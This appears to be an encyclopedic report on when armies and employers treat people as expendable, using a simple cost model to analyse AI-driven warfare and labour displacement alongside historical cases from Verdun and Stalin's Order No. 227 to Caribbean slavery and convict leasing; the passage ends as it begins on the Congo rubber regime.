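# Human expendability in AI-driven military and industrial competition

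## What does it mean for people to be expendable?

People are expendable when an army, a state or an employer finds them useful but would rather replace them than protect them. The best-known term for such people is "cannon fodder", an old insult for infantry sent to absorb enemy fire. Some employers of forced labour have treated workers in much the same way. The subject is topical again because warring states and competing firms now give some of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), software that does tasks that used to require human judgement. Writers disagree about where this leads. Machines may take over the deadly jobs, but competition may also make it easier to sacrifice people, or leave a great many with nothing to offer that the powerful depend on.

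Merriam-Webster defines *expendable* as "more easily or economically replaced than rescued, salvaged, or protected", and Dictionary.com gives a military sense that covers personnel as well as equipment and supplies. In this report, a person is expendable to a decision-maker who has a use for them and accepts their death or ruin because someone equally able can easily or cheaply replace them. Expendability therefore depends on who is deciding, so the same medic may be expendable to a ministry and irreplaceable to her platoon.

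American defence officials call some machines "attritable", a milder word than "expendable". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the official description of attritable aircraft as reusable, uncrewed and cheap enough for a commander to "tolerate putting them at risk". In 2020 the Air Force had in mind a price of $2 million to $20 million each. Expendability means extending this tolerance of risk from aircraft to people.

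Fishing crews and paratroopers who die on the job were expendable only if somebody in charge skipped a protection because they valued those lives less than the protection. *Cannon Fodder, or a Soldier's Right to Life* (2023), a law review article, cites a secret Pentagon study from early in the Iraq War, which found that about 80 percent of the marines who died of upper-body wounds could have survived with extra body armour. The armour was available, but the Pentagon had decided not to provide it. That looks a lot like expendability, although the figure can't show whether officials judged the marines' lives to be worth less than the armour or never considered them at all.

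Choosing to sacrifice oneself is also different from being expendable. A soldier who volunteers to hold a bridge while the others escape chooses to give up his life, whereas a conscript has no such choice. Mohamed's *We Want You* describes a Russian conscript in 2022 shouting at a local official that he and the men around him were cannon fodder. Russians who refuse to serve risk up to ten years in prison. But volunteers can be expendable too, because expendability depends on the attitude of whoever gives the order, and a commander can value volunteers' lives as little as conscripts'.

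Treating people as expendable also differs from killing them deliberately. Armies want enemy soldiers dead or out of the fight, and the law gives them wide freedom to pursue that aim. Blum (2010), in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers*, notes that enemy soldiers are lawful targets while asleep in barracks or swimming in a lake. An officer who sends his own men across a minefield, by contrast, would be glad if they all survived, but he won't give up much to make that more likely.

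### Used up, unneeded, or in the way

Loose talk of "disposable people" runs together three conditions that have different causes.

Some people are used up as inputs. *Disposable People*, Bales's investigation of modern slavery at brick kilns in Pakistan and elsewhere, describes enslaved workers who "are cheap, require little care, and are disposable". Earlier slaveholders had some reason to look after the people they enslaved, who were a long-term investment. A review of the book in Times Higher Education attributes the disposability to a surplus of potential slaves so large, and so cheap to acquire, that a slaveholder can instantly replace one who is worn out. Slaveholders therefore need labour without needing any particular worker to provide it.

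People can also be expendable because they are no longer needed. If they contribute nothing that a ruler or firm depends on, nobody has a reason to work them to death or a selfish reason to keep them alive. The usual example is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and has little need to tax its people's work. Its government can close a village clinic without losing revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, uses such states to show how governments that rely less on their citizens grow more independent of them.

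Finally, bystanders die as a side effect of actions aimed at others. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) describes a unit of US Marines that went without supporting fire against insurgents planting roadside bombs. Traditional military ethics would have allowed the fire even at some risk to civilians, as long as the Marines did not aim at civilians and used no more force than they needed. The legal rule of proportionality limits that permission by forbidding attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

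The remedies differ as much as the causes. A shortage of workers might protect the man at the kiln, since his owner could no longer replace him so easily, but it would do nothing for a family living next to a target. A person can also move from one condition to another, as when a mine's owners work a man to exhaustion for as long as they need him, then automate the mine and forget about him.

### A bookkeeping rule

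What follows is this report's own device for keeping the arguments apart. It is not a finding, and no real general or manager fits it completely. Imagine a decision-maker who cares about winning and about nothing else. He faces a task that will kill whoever does it, and he counts four quantities in the same units:

- B, the gain to him if the task gets done
- R, the replacement cost of the person who dies
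- P, the penalty he expects for the death, whether political, legal or disciplinary
- M, the machines he expects to lose if he sends machines (their price times the number of losses)

He is willing to sacrifice a life when B > R + P. He sends machines when M < R + P and B > M, since otherwise the task isn't worth the machines. If B exceeds neither R + P nor M, he leaves the task undone. The numbers below are invented.

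| Situation | B | R | P | M | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines are dear | 100 | 30 | 30 | 90 | Sends a person |
| Machines get cheaper | 100 | 30 | 30 | 40 | Sends machines |
| Then recruits get cheaper | 100 | 5 | 30 | 40 | Sends a person |
| Or penalties lapse | 100 | 30 | 5 | 40 | Sends a person |
| Minor task, dear machines | 50 | 30 | 30 | 90 | Leaves it undone |
| Minor task, cheap machines | 50 | 30 | 30 | 40 | Sends machines |

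In the second row, cheaper machines save a person. The machines cost the same in the third and fourth rows, but a person dies because R + P has dropped from 60 to 35. Cheap robots protect people only if a human death costs the decision-maker more than the robot does.

Governments can change both terms. In September 2022 Russia ordered the mobilisation of 300,000 people with previous military training, which is among the most direct ways a state can lower R. Courts affect P. *Cannon Fodder, or a Soldier's Right to Life* contrasts a 2013 UK Supreme Court ruling that sending soldiers out in vehicles too weak to protect them could breach their human rights with the American *Feres* doctrine, which bars service members from suing the government over injuries incident to their service.

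Most tasks don't kill with certainty, which makes it more likely that people are sent to do them. If a supply run kills one carrier in ten, R + P counts for a tenth of its value, 6 instead of 60. He then sends a robot priced at 10 only if he expects to lose it on fewer than six runs in ten. Humans can therefore keep doing moderately dangerous work long after machines have taken over the suicidal work.

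One real case involved a trade-off between M and a man's life. *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (Haladei, 2025) reports a Ukrainian medical battalion's account of rescuing a wounded soldier who had been stuck in a Russian-controlled settlement for 33 days. The battalion lost six robots trying to reach him, four of them borrowed from neighbouring units, before the seventh got him out. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) puts the successful trip at 64 kilometres and judges the exchange justified compared with repeatedly sending rescue teams through terrain watched by drones. *Drones Robots and New Cost of War* (Bidochko, 2026) describes Ukraine as "spending machines to save people it cannot replace". In the terms used here, R is high. The battalion was willing to send another robot after losing six, but one rescue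 that the army was happy to publicise is weak evidence of how it usually decides.

M is also easy to underestimate. In Small Wars Journal's *Addressing and Amending "Attritability" of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026), James Giordano and John Bitterman argue that the price leaves out what an enemy learns from a captured machine and how fast factories can build the next one. Even at $35,000 each, losing 10,000 drones a month costs $350 million in production alone. An army that runs short of machines faces a higher M, and under the rule it goes back to using people.

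For bystanders R is zero, since the army has lost nobody it must replace. Everything that protects them has to come through P.

Now set B to zero, so that the person has nothing to contribute. R also falls to zero, because no one replaces a worker he has no use for. B > R + P can't hold, so nobody will order this person to their death. But the person still isn't safe, because their food, housing and medical care cost something, say 10 a year, and the decision-maker gets nothing in return. Their survival depends on whether anyone will pay that 10, either because a law or a political threat forces the payment or because the payer cares about something besides winning.

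### What AI changes

AI affects these terms by doing people's work, directing it, and speeding up decisions. When AI does the work, it lowers M, and if it does enough, it pushes B towards zero for the people it displaces. Direction includes algorithmic management, in which software assigns, paces and monitors work and disciplines workers, and military decision support, in which AI proposes targets, plans or priorities for people to approve. Good direction could lower R if a newcomer following prompts can replace someone experienced. Speed mostly affects P, because a penalty deters only if someone has time to notice and object, and fast decisions leave less time for that.

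Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people can do. AGI would take substitution to its limit, with B close to zero for most people in most jobs, including soldiering.

The machines now at the front in Ukraine are a long way from that. A ground robot is an uncrewed ground vehicle, steered from a distance or partly by its own software, and in Ukraine a person usually steers it. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post in September 2026, describes operators in a command centre using handheld controllers to fire a robot's machine gun at a tree line. The robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days in late 2025 was also remote-controlled and needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. Software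 is starting to play a larger part. Bidochko reports that the robot Ukraine landed on the Kinburn Spit in July 2026 carried a gun with AI-assisted targeting. That still falls short of an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), remote operation doesn't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, but the operator survives when the enemy destroys the robot.

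### Where opinion divides

One hope is that AI will spare people. In April 2026, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, claimed that robots had saved lives more than 22,000 times in three months, counting every mission on which a machine went in place of a soldier (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026, *'Robots don't bleed'*). This overstates the number of lives saved, because most soldiers would have survived a mission. If one in twenty people carrying water down a track would have died, a robot that goes instead saves a twentieth of a life on average, which is still well worth having.

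Others expect AI to make people more expendable. Part of the worry is that a prompted novice can replace R, the veteran. The better-documented part concerns the decision to fight at all. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) argues that such technologies can reduce the risk to each individual and still make the use of force more likely, and Giordano and Bitterman make a similar case about machines that leaders regard as disposable. The last two rows of the table show how a task nobody would have attempted becomes worth attempting. If deaths per operation halve while the number of operations triples, total deaths rise by half. Giordano and Bitterman describe a risk to plan for and give no count of wars that cheap drones have started.

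A third group thinks the real danger is that AI makes people unneeded. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an online essay, argues that people have a little power over their rulers because they can refuse to work or fight, and that they lose it once AI does both.

Other writers expect institutions to decide the outcome, whatever the machines can do. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, accepts much of the fear about unneeded citizens and concludes that governments should pass the tax now, while they still have a reason to care. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* lists reasons why its own prediction might fail. It considers institutional inertia the most likely, because everyone with a stake in the present system would keep it going, and suggests this might last long enough to get through the dangerous period. *Position* favours passing the tax over relying on that inertia.

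## When have armies treated soldiers as replaceable material?

A commander may underestimate how many men an attack will lose, so a long casualty list doesn't prove that he considered them expendable. His decisions after he knew the losses are better evidence. Four twentieth-century cases offer such evidence: the battles of Verdun and the Somme in 1916, the Soviet order of 1942 that forbade retreat, Iran's volunteer assaults in its war with Iraq, and Japan's suicide attacks of 1944–45. Legends have grown up around all four, especially about the "human wave".

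### The human wave

Edward O'Dowd, a US Army analyst, defines a human wave attack as a frontal assault by densely packed infantry who don't try to shield or hide their movement. The attacker tries to get as many people as possible to close range, where the shock may make the defenders break. Hand-to-hand fighting requires little training or organisation and few heavy weapons, but the attackers need courage, high morale or coercion to keep advancing under fire. The method therefore suits an army that lacks skill, guns or time and has firm control over many people.

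Whether a massed charge works depends on how fast the defenders can shoot. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 attackers need two minutes to cross open ground and the defenders can hit 300 a minute. Then 600 fall and 400 arrive. If only 500 had set out, none would have arrived. If machine guns double the defenders' rate of fire, all 1,000 fall. Japanese massed charges often broke Chinese units that had only bolt-action rifles, but usually failed against Americans with automatic weapons.

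The phrase "human wave" is most familiar from the Korean War, where it is partly wrong. Chinese troops typically attacked at night in small teams, on a narrow front, at the weakest point they could find. They crawled to within grenade range before attacking, and if the first team failed, another went for the same spot. Once through, the main force moved into the enemy's rear. American soldiers mocked talk of Chinese "hordes" by asking how many there were in a platoon, and S.L.A. Marshall, who studied the fighting for the US Army, thought the Chinese rarely used dense formations to absorb fire.

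Attacking in small, well-hidden teams didn't necessarily mean that Chinese commanders were careful with lives. Because of poor communications and tight political control, units often repeated an attack until they broke through or ran out of ammunition, however many soldiers they lost.

### Verdun

On 21 February 1916 the German 5th Army attacked the French fortress of Verdun, and the battle lasted until December. It has become the standard example of attrition, fighting that aims to win by wearing down the enemy's men and material faster than one's own. The German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, later claimed he had planned it that way. *Erich von Falkenhayn's "Christmas Memorandum"*, which he published in 1920 and presented as a document from December 1915, argues that the French would have to use their very last man to defend Verdun or Belfort. France would then "bleed to death" whether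 or not the Germans reached their target.

Historians disagree about whether this was the plan. Krumeich (2017), in *Die Bedeutung der „Festung Verdun“ für die deutscher Planung 1916*, treats the memorandum as almost certainly a later fabrication. He finds no source from before March 1916 that mentions bleeding the French, but he does find a paper of 4 January 1916 by the 5th Army's chief of staff, Constantin Schmidt von Knobelsdorf, about taking the fortress quickly. The Germans had an ordinary military reason to want it, since French troops could strike from Verdun at the German flank and supply lines. Verdun wasn't yet a national symbol, and the French had seriously considered giving it up and had already moved some of its guns elsewhere.

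The historian Robert Foley argues the opposite in Defence-in-Depth's *The Battle of Verdun and German Strategy in 1916* (2016). His argument doesn't depend on the memorandum, because he thinks other evidence shows what Falkenhayn wanted. France had to conscript nearly 85 percent of its eligible men to field an army about the size of Germany's, while Germany conscripted less than half of its own. Late in 1915, German intelligence estimated that the French army had nearly 500,000 fewer men than in August 1914. According to Foley, the German 5th Army was to seize the heights east of the Meuse and let the French army destroy itself trying to retake them. He distrusts much of the later testimony against this account because the officers who gave it wanted to distance themselves from a battle that Germans had come to hate.

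One entry in the diary of Hans von Plessen, the Kaiser's adjutant, supports Foley's argument. It records a conversation on 3 December 1915 in which Falkenhayn said he expected the Allies to attack in the west and bleed themselves white. That is earlier than Krumeich's cut-off of March, but predicting Allied attacks is not the same as planning to use Verdun as bait. *Schlacht von Verdun*, a paper from the German parliament, describes the bleeding story as an excuse invented afterwards and attributes this view to historical research as a whole, which overstates how far historians agree.

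The 5th Army failed to take the heights, and by about April 1916, Foley writes, it was arguing for more attacks on the grounds that the French were losing men at a much higher rate. Whatever Falkenhayn had first intended, German commanders were now knowingly sacrificing their own soldiers to inflict losses on the French.

They were also wrong about the rate. Defence-in-Depth gives close to 400,000 French and 340,000 German casualties, a ratio of less than 1.2 to 1. Figures for the dead alone are less certain. Mémorial de Verdun's *The Battle of Verdun* counts 163,000 French dead. Osprey Publishing's *The Battle of Verdun 100th Anniversary* (2016) gives 61,000 dead and 101,000 missing, almost the same total, so the memorial evidently counted the missing as dead. But "missing" also included prisoners, as 1914-1918-Online's *War Losses* (2014) explains. Estimates of the German dead range from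 about 71,000 to 143,000 for much the same reason.

Both armies kept the Battle of Verdun going by rotating whole divisions through it, about three-quarters of all French divisions and a third of the German ones. According to Osprey Publishing, the front line at the end of 1916 was almost exactly where it had been in February.

### The Somme

The Allies also had an attrition plan. Philpott (2014), in *Somme, Battles of*, describes the Somme offensive as part of a general Allied effort to overstretch the German and Austro-Hungarian armies. With the French tied down at Verdun, Britain's New Armies, mostly wartime volunteers with incomplete training, took the main role.

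On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Somme, the British suffered some 57,000 casualties, including more than 19,000 killed. The planning suggests misjudgement more than indifference, though the day is the usual symbol of generals who didn't care about their soldiers. British guns had fired over 1.5 million shells in a week, and the commanders expected the bombardment to cut the wire and incapacitate the defenders. But the guns were spread too thinly, and many shells were defective. The French, with fewer divisions and better artillery tactics, took their objectives the same day with about 1,600 casualties.

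The fighting that followed better fits the charge that commanders treated soldiers as expendable. From late July into September, British units attacked fortified villages and woods in local operations that Philpott calls generally ineffective, though they wore down both sides. By then commanders must have known how heavy the casualties would be. Britain could sustain these losses partly because it had introduced conscription early in 1916.

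The British suffered 420,000 casualties in the whole battle and the French 202,000. Philpott thinks the Germans probably lost more than 500,000, but estimates range from under 240,000 to 600,000. On the lowest estimate, the Allies lost more than five men for every two Germans, and on the highest, the two sides lost about equally. Philpott still counts the battle as a shift in the Allies' favour, because Germany could not sustain its losses and withdrew to a new defensive line in the spring of 1917 to avoid another such battle. The British did not enter Bapaume, an objective of the offensive's first phase, until 17 March 1917.

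### How the side that loses more men can win

Philpott's verdict sounds odd until one compares losses with reserves. Take two invented armies, neither of which is getting new recruits:

| | Larger side | Smaller side |
|---|---|---|
| Men it can still send | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Men it loses each month | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Months until it runs out | 25 | 20 |

The larger side loses two men for every one the enemy loses, but it still wins with five months to spare because it started with two and a half times as many. If neither side gets recruits, a side can win as long as the ratio of its losses to the enemy's is lower than the ratio of its reserves to the enemy's.

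Recruits can change which side runs out first. If the smaller side trains 5,000 new men a month, its reserves shrink by only 15,000 a month and last almost 27 months, longer than the larger side's. If the larger side then calls up 10,000 a month, it lasts 33 months and wins. This is why a general fighting a war of attrition cares so much about next year's conscripts.

Hardly any army fights until it has nobody left, though. If the larger side, still without recruits, has a government or soldiers who will give up after 700,000 casualties, it loses the war after seventeen and a half months with 300,000 men left. On Foley's reading, Falkenhayn was betting on such a limit, because he thought elected French politicians would make peace rather than answer for the dead. The politicians didn't make peace, although many French units refused to attack in 1917.

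Defence-in-Depth's figures for Verdun and Philpott's for the Somme add up to about 1.02 million Allied losses and 840,000 German ones, or roughly six for every five. The Allies could sustain that rate for longer than Germany could, provided their soldiers and voters put up with it.

### Order No. 227

*Not One Step Back* (1942), the English text of Joseph Stalin's Order No. 227, told Soviet soldiers that "We no longer have superiority over enemy in human resources", although popular accounts of the Eastern Front often describe the Soviet supply of men as endless. By July 1942 German forces were driving towards Stalingrad and the oil of the Caucasus, and the Soviet Union had already lost Ukraine, Belorussia and the Baltic states, along with the people who lived there. In Stalin's view, soldiers who thought the country could keep retreating because it was so large and populous were helping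 the enemy.

The order required each front, the Soviet name for a group of armies, to form one to three penal battalions of 800 disgraced officers, and each army to form five to ten penal companies for other ranks. These units went to the most difficult sectors so that the men could "redeem their crimes against the Motherland by blood". Each army also had to station three to five well-armed blocking detachments behind unstable divisions to shoot "panic-mongers and cowards". Stalin presented these measures as a lesson from the Germans, who by his account had formed 100 penal companies after their winter retreat.

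Merridale's *Stalin's Order No. 227* says that, at Stalin's insistence, the army never printed the order for general distribution. Officers had to make sure every man and woman in the forces heard it.

According to Military Wiki, a weak source because volunteers write it, 24,993 people served in Soviet penal units by the end of 1942, 177,694 in 1943 and 427,910 over the whole war. If those figures are right, the units held about one in eighty of the roughly 34 million people who served in the Soviet forces, too few for the army to have depended mainly on convicts driven forward by machine guns. The figures don't cover deaths, and the wording of the order isn't evidence of how often the blocking detachments fired.

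A less famous part of the order may have endangered ordinary soldiers more. Commanders at every level from company to army faced treatment as traitors or a court martial if they retreated without permission. Stalin's order thus penalized commanders for sparing lives, instead of imposing P, a penalty for losing them. An officer could be shot for pulling his regiment back from a worthless ridge in time to save it, even though staying and losing the regiment would have complied with the order.

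The Germans still reached Stalingrad, where the Red Army surrounded them in November. It is hard to say how much the order contributed. Stalin also cited the growing supply of tanks, planes and artillery from Soviet factories as a reason for confidence.

### Iran's volunteers

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. Iran had about three times Iraq's population, but the 1979 revolution had cut it off from the United States, its main supplier of weapons and spare parts. It also had the Basij, a volunteer militia founded in April 1980. Some of Iran's large offensives combined the militia's numbers with religious fervour in attacks that observers described as human waves.

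In February 1983, Iran attacked 60,000 Iraqis with 200,000 men in Operation Before the Dawn, according to commonly cited but rough figures. By the same figures, Iran lost 5,000 dead, 12,000 wounded and more than 100 tanks, and gained only a little unimportant ground, while Iraq lost 2,000 dead and 60 tanks. Two and a half Iranians died for every Iraqi, but Iran's dead were a smaller share of its force, 2.5 percent against 3.3. By the arithmetic of attrition, Iran could sustain those deaths, but the loss of tanks was much harder to sustain. When the war ended in 1988, neither side had gained much territory.

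The best-known story from the Iran-Iraq War is that Iran sent boys to clear minefields with their bodies, each wearing a plastic key to paradise. Parts of this story are well supported, and boys certainly fought. Iran honours Mohammad Hossein Fahmideh, who died at 13 in October 1980 after reportedly throwing himself under an Iraqi tank with a belt of grenades, and an Iranian memoir describes 23 prisoners aged 13 to 17 whom Iraq captured in 1982. Because the Iranian state itself celebrates these boys, their service can't be dismissed as enemy propaganda, though the details of Fahmideh's death may have been embellished.

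The leadership also sought young volunteers who would risk death to open paths through minefields. Accounts of the keys are less certain. Elaine Sciolino of the New York Times wrote that she had seen soldiers with small gold keys on their uniforms, while other reports describe plastic or brass ones. A key on a uniform is evidence of what a soldier believed or had been promised, but not of how he died. None of this evidence establishes how many children were killed by mines, so confident totals deserve suspicion.

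These boys were volunteers in name only. A 13-year-old who has heard that death in battle leads straight to paradise makes a very different choice from a soldier who weighs the odds and stays behind to hold a bridge.

### Japan in 1944–45

On 7 July 1944, with the battle for the Pacific island of Saipan lost, General Yoshitsugu Saitō ordered a last charge. Almost 4,300 people took part, including walking wounded and some civilians, and many had no weapons. They fought two American battalions for 15 hours and caused nearly 1,000 casualties. Almost all the attackers died, and the Americans held the island.

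Nobody could send Saitō replacements, and Japan was never going to get the garrison back, so it would be a stretch to say that he thought his men were easy to replace. They had no future use to the army, because they could survive only by surrendering, and Japan's military government taught that surrender was worse than death. Saitō had already counted them as lost, so he could sacrifice them without losing anything more.

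From October 1944, Japan also sent pilots to crash their aircraft into Allied ships. Estimates put the deaths at nearly 4,000 pilots and several thousand Allied sailors. Japan had lost most of its experienced pilots and lacked the fuel and time to train new ones. A novice on an ordinary bombing run would probably die without hitting anything, so the command, expecting to lose him anyway, had him crash into the target for a better chance of a hit. The attacks sank dozens of ships but didn't stop the American advance.

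Japanese commanders chose different tactics, so the fixed code of honour that people sometimes cite can't be the whole explanation. On Iwo Jima in 1945, General Tadamichi Kuribayashi forbade mass charges and made his men fight from deep underground shelters. He did this to inflict more casualties on the Americans, not to save his garrison, nearly all of which died. American casualties, counting the wounded, exceeded Japanese ones.

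### What the cases have in common

All these governments told their people that the war was a matter of national survival, which made B, the gain from a task, look enormous. Few commanders had to fear punishment for spending lives. Iran and Japan went further and made death an honour, so that a dead boy could be worth something to the state as an example. Such praise reduces P just as a lack of courts does.

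Armies have treated soldiers as expendable both when recruits were plentiful and when they were scarce. Plentiful recruits help explain the Somme and Iran's offensives, but Stalin issued his order because he was running short of people, and Saitō's garrison was irreplaceable. A shortage makes each soldier more valuable, but it also brings defeat closer, and a commander who fears defeat enough will sacrifice them anyway. Scarce equipment fits the Iranian and Japanese cases well but fits 1916 badly, since the Germans brought unprecedented numbers of guns to Verdun.

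Democracies have also treated soldiers as replaceable. Britain and France had elected parliaments and newspapers, yet they continued the Battle of the Somme for 141 days. Their armies did learn during the battle. On 26 September the British used a concentrated bombardment and new infantry tactics to take Thiepval, where every assault on 1 July had failed. Their commanders also wanted their men to survive an attack, if only so they could fight again, whereas a Japanese suicide mission could succeed only if the pilot died.

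## When have employers and states worked people to death?

Unlike a general, who wants victory, an employer usually wants money, and his accounts sometimes record what a worker's life was worth to him. The fullest of these records come from coerced labour, which people do only because of force or threat. Caribbean sugar planters argued over whether it was cheaper to keep enslaved people alive or to buy replacements.

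### Sugar

Sugar cane spoils within about a day of cutting, so a plantation needed its own mill and enough people to work the fields and the mill at the same time. In *Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean*, Burnard (2023) calls these estates "factories in the fields". Overseers used whips to force people to work, and women increasingly did the heaviest labor.

In Jamaica, deaths exceeded births by 2.5 percent of the enslaved population a year between 1726 and 1750, and by 3.4 percent over the next quarter-century. At the second rate, a population without newcomers halves in twenty years. In the Windward Islands, where Britain was setting up new plantations after 1763, the loss was 11.3 percent a year, which would halve a population in under six years. Slave traders made up the losses by bringing about two million Africans to the British Caribbean in the eighteenth century, of whom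 nearly 120,000 were sent straight on to other colonies. Yet the enslaved population in 1800 was only 591,000.

Slavery didn't have this effect everywhere. Virginia imported about 101,000 Africans before banning further imports in 1778, and by 1807 it had 380,000 enslaved people, more than Jamaica, according to *A Tale of Two Plantations*. Births explain the difference. About half the enslaved women in the British Caribbean in the mid-eighteenth century had no children, compared with a tenth in the United States. In *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, Morgan (2006) attributes the Caribbean women's childlessness mainly to poor food and the work that sugar required.

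### Buy or rear?

In 1751 an Antiguan planter told the captain of a slave ship that planters had calculated it was cheaper to wear enslaved people out and buy others than to give them moderate work and enough food to reach old age. He said he knew of estates where an enslaved person seldom lived more than nine years. The captain wrote this down over thirty years later, when he had turned against the trade, so the nine-year figure is not a reliable statistic, but the planters' cost comparison is easy to reconstruct.

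A newly arrived captive cost about £50 in the 1770s. Edward Long, a Jamaican planter who published a history of the island in 1774, estimated that an estate with 300 enslaved people would clear over £5,000 a year, or nearly £17 a head. At that rate, a buyer got his £50 back in three years and took in £150 over nine. The £17 is only a rough guide to what one worker earned him, because it averages in children and old people, who did less, and includes what the land and the mill contributed.

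Now suppose lighter work and better food would have doubled those nine years to eighteen (an invented figure). Replacing a worker every nine years costs £5.56 a year, and every eighteen years half as much, so the longer life saves the owner £2.78 a year, about a sixth of the £17. If the better treatment costs him more than that in food and lost sugar, he makes more money by working people to death. At a price of £100 per worker, the saving doubles to about a third of the £17, so owners should take more care of workers when replacements are more expensive.

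Instead of buying a worker for the same £50, an owner could rear a child. If the child took fourteen years to become a full worker, the owner could spend £3.57 a year before buying became cheaper. But many children died. If one in two died, on average halfway through childhood, he paid for 21 years of childhood to get one adult, which lowered the limit to £2.38 a year. If he also lost four months of the mother's work to each of the two pregnancies, £1.85 was left for a year's food, clothing and care. The death rate and the months of lost work are assumptions, but planters did make this comparison, as Morgan reports, and before 1807 they regarded buying as a necessity.

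Buying captives was cheap partly because African families had already raised them for their first fourteen years. Captors only had to seize people and get them to the coast. Khan (2022) attributes low prices in Africa to insecure ownership and cites historians who argue that captives could escape or revolt more easily near home.

### When replacements became dearer

Slave prices rose sharply in the second half of the eighteenth century, and historians disagree about whether Jamaica's losses of enslaved people then rose or fell. Burnard, whose figures show losses growing after 1750, says planters responded to more expensive labour and cheaper sugar by driving people harder. The average enslaved sugar worker produced twice as much in 1810 as in 1750. Sheridan (1983) calculates that losses fell from 3.5 percent a year in the second quarter of the century to 2.7 percent in the third and 2.0 percent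 in the fourth, partly because of better food and clothing. Sheridan calls these calculations crude.

Parliament provided a sharper test in 1807, when it outlawed British slave trading from Africa. Afterwards, a Jamaican planter who wanted another enslaved adult had to get one from another slaveholder or break the law. In an 1804 letter, published in Morgan's *Edward Long's observations on Jamaican slavery and British slave trade abolition*, Long accepted that the trade might end and that planters could then concentrate on improving conditions.

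Until about 1970, most historians thought that planters in the British West Indies had worked enslaved people to death, but later research has disputed this, according to *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery* (Ward, 2018). Jamaica's registers appear to support the older view, since deaths among enslaved people exceeded births by a growing margin between 1817 and 1832. *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (Ward, 2022) attributes this to the African-born population, which was ageing and had no young captives arriving to offset its deaths. By the late 1820s the island-born population was replacing itself, and many more infants and young children were surviving. Because these children couldn't do productive work for years, Ward infers from their improved survival that slaveholders were looking after their long-term capital.

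The adults who had to keep the estates running may not have benefited. Joseph Foster Barham, the owner of Jamaica's Mesopotamia estate, stopped buying new Africans in 1792 because the trade appalled him. The estate then sent more women into the cane fields. Brasenose College's *Research Sketch*, by Simon Smith and Martin Forster, estimates that women who arrived after 1792 had a 55 to 75 percent higher risk of death than women who arrived earlier, and that constant fieldwork shortened survival by about 30 percent. Gosse, in *Abolition and Plantation Management in Jamaica*, also argues that enslaved people's health declined seriously after 1807 because planters failed to reform how they organised work.

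Ward and Smith may both be right. A labor shortage gives owners more reason to care for each worker, but it also leaves fewer people to cut the same amount of cane. An owner might feed the infants who would become his next workforce while driving their mothers harder. But evidence from one estate can't establish what happened across the island, and Ward finds no general deterioration.

Even on the hopeful reading, the higher cost of replacing enslaved people changed less than the arithmetic would lead us to expect. As many as a third of enslaved women were still childless at emancipation. Smith (2018), in *'Not that of mere accident, but of humane treatment'*, found more births than deaths at one sugar estate in St Vincent and describes this as exceptional for a Caribbean plantation. Politics also changed at the same time as prices. Britain required its colonies to register enslaved people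 from 1816 and began supervising their treatment in 1823, so P, the penalty an owner could expect, may have risen along with R, the replacement cost.

### Renting people instead of owning them

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, except as a punishment for crime. Southern states used the exception to lease prisoners, mostly Black men, to private companies. *Freedom and Convict Leasing in the Postbellum South* (Muller, 2018) describes how Georgia's lessees paid for a fixed number of prisoners and also paid to house, feed and guard them. In Alabama, a coal company paid $9 to $18.50 a month for each man, depending on his abilities, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System*.

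A lessee had less financial reason than a slaveholder to keep a man alive, because he lost no capital when the man died. Suppose, using invented numbers, that medical care and dry quarters cost $30 a year per worker and prevent one death a year among every twenty workers. An owner with $800 tied up in each worker avoids an expected loss of $40 per worker, so he pays for the care. A lessee who would lose only the $50 he spent on training avoids an expected loss of $2.50, so he doesn't. Brinkley (1999), in a review of *One Dies, Get Another*, states the same principle, that when a replacement is free, money spent on upkeep only lowers profits.

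A quarter of Alabama's Black leased convicts died in 1873. By the 1890s, state inspectors were visiting the prisons regularly and had reduced workloads and punishments for state prisoners. Counties also leased out prisoners, who had much less protection. In 1896 the mines held 1,710 state prisoners and 745 county prisoners. Over the previous two years, 233 state prisoners and 181 county prisoners had died, which is about 7 percent and 12 percent of those headcounts per year. The companies had no capital invested in either group, so the gap suggests that even modest inspection saved lives.

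Coal officials often faked reports of bad conduct to lengthen the sentences of experienced miners, whose skills were scarce. The same officials often sent sick and dying men home.

The courts supplied replacements, and by 1880 Black Georgians were in prison at more than twelve times the rate of white Georgians. Muller finds that Black men were more likely to go to prison for property crimes in cities and in counties where Black people owned more land. In the cotton counties, white landowners often stepped in to stop the courts from imprisoning their workers. The landowners' need for labor protected these workers from convict leasing, but it also kept them dependent on the landowners. Leasing never came close to slavery in scale. Enslaved people made up 44 percent of Georgia's population in 1860, while leased convicts made up less than a tenth of one percent in 1880.

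Mancini (1996), in *One Dies, Get Another*, argues that convict leasing ended because of rising lease prices and economic decline, and that moral protest played a minor part. That fits the replacement-cost account, although the torture and death of a prisoner in 1924 also led to an investigation in Alabama, the last state to give up leasing. After abolition, prisoners worked on chain gangs for public bodies, and Brinkley judges that their lives changed little.

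### Rubber in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his own possession from 1885 to 1908. Demand for tyres made wild rubber valuable in the 1890s, and Leopold's officials and the companies he favoured imposed rubber quotas on villages. Men spent days or weeks in the forest tapping vines. Soldiers held their wives hostage until the men delivered enough, and attacked villages that resisted or fell short. Officers often demanded a severed hand for each cartridge a soldier used, as proof that he hadn't wasted it.

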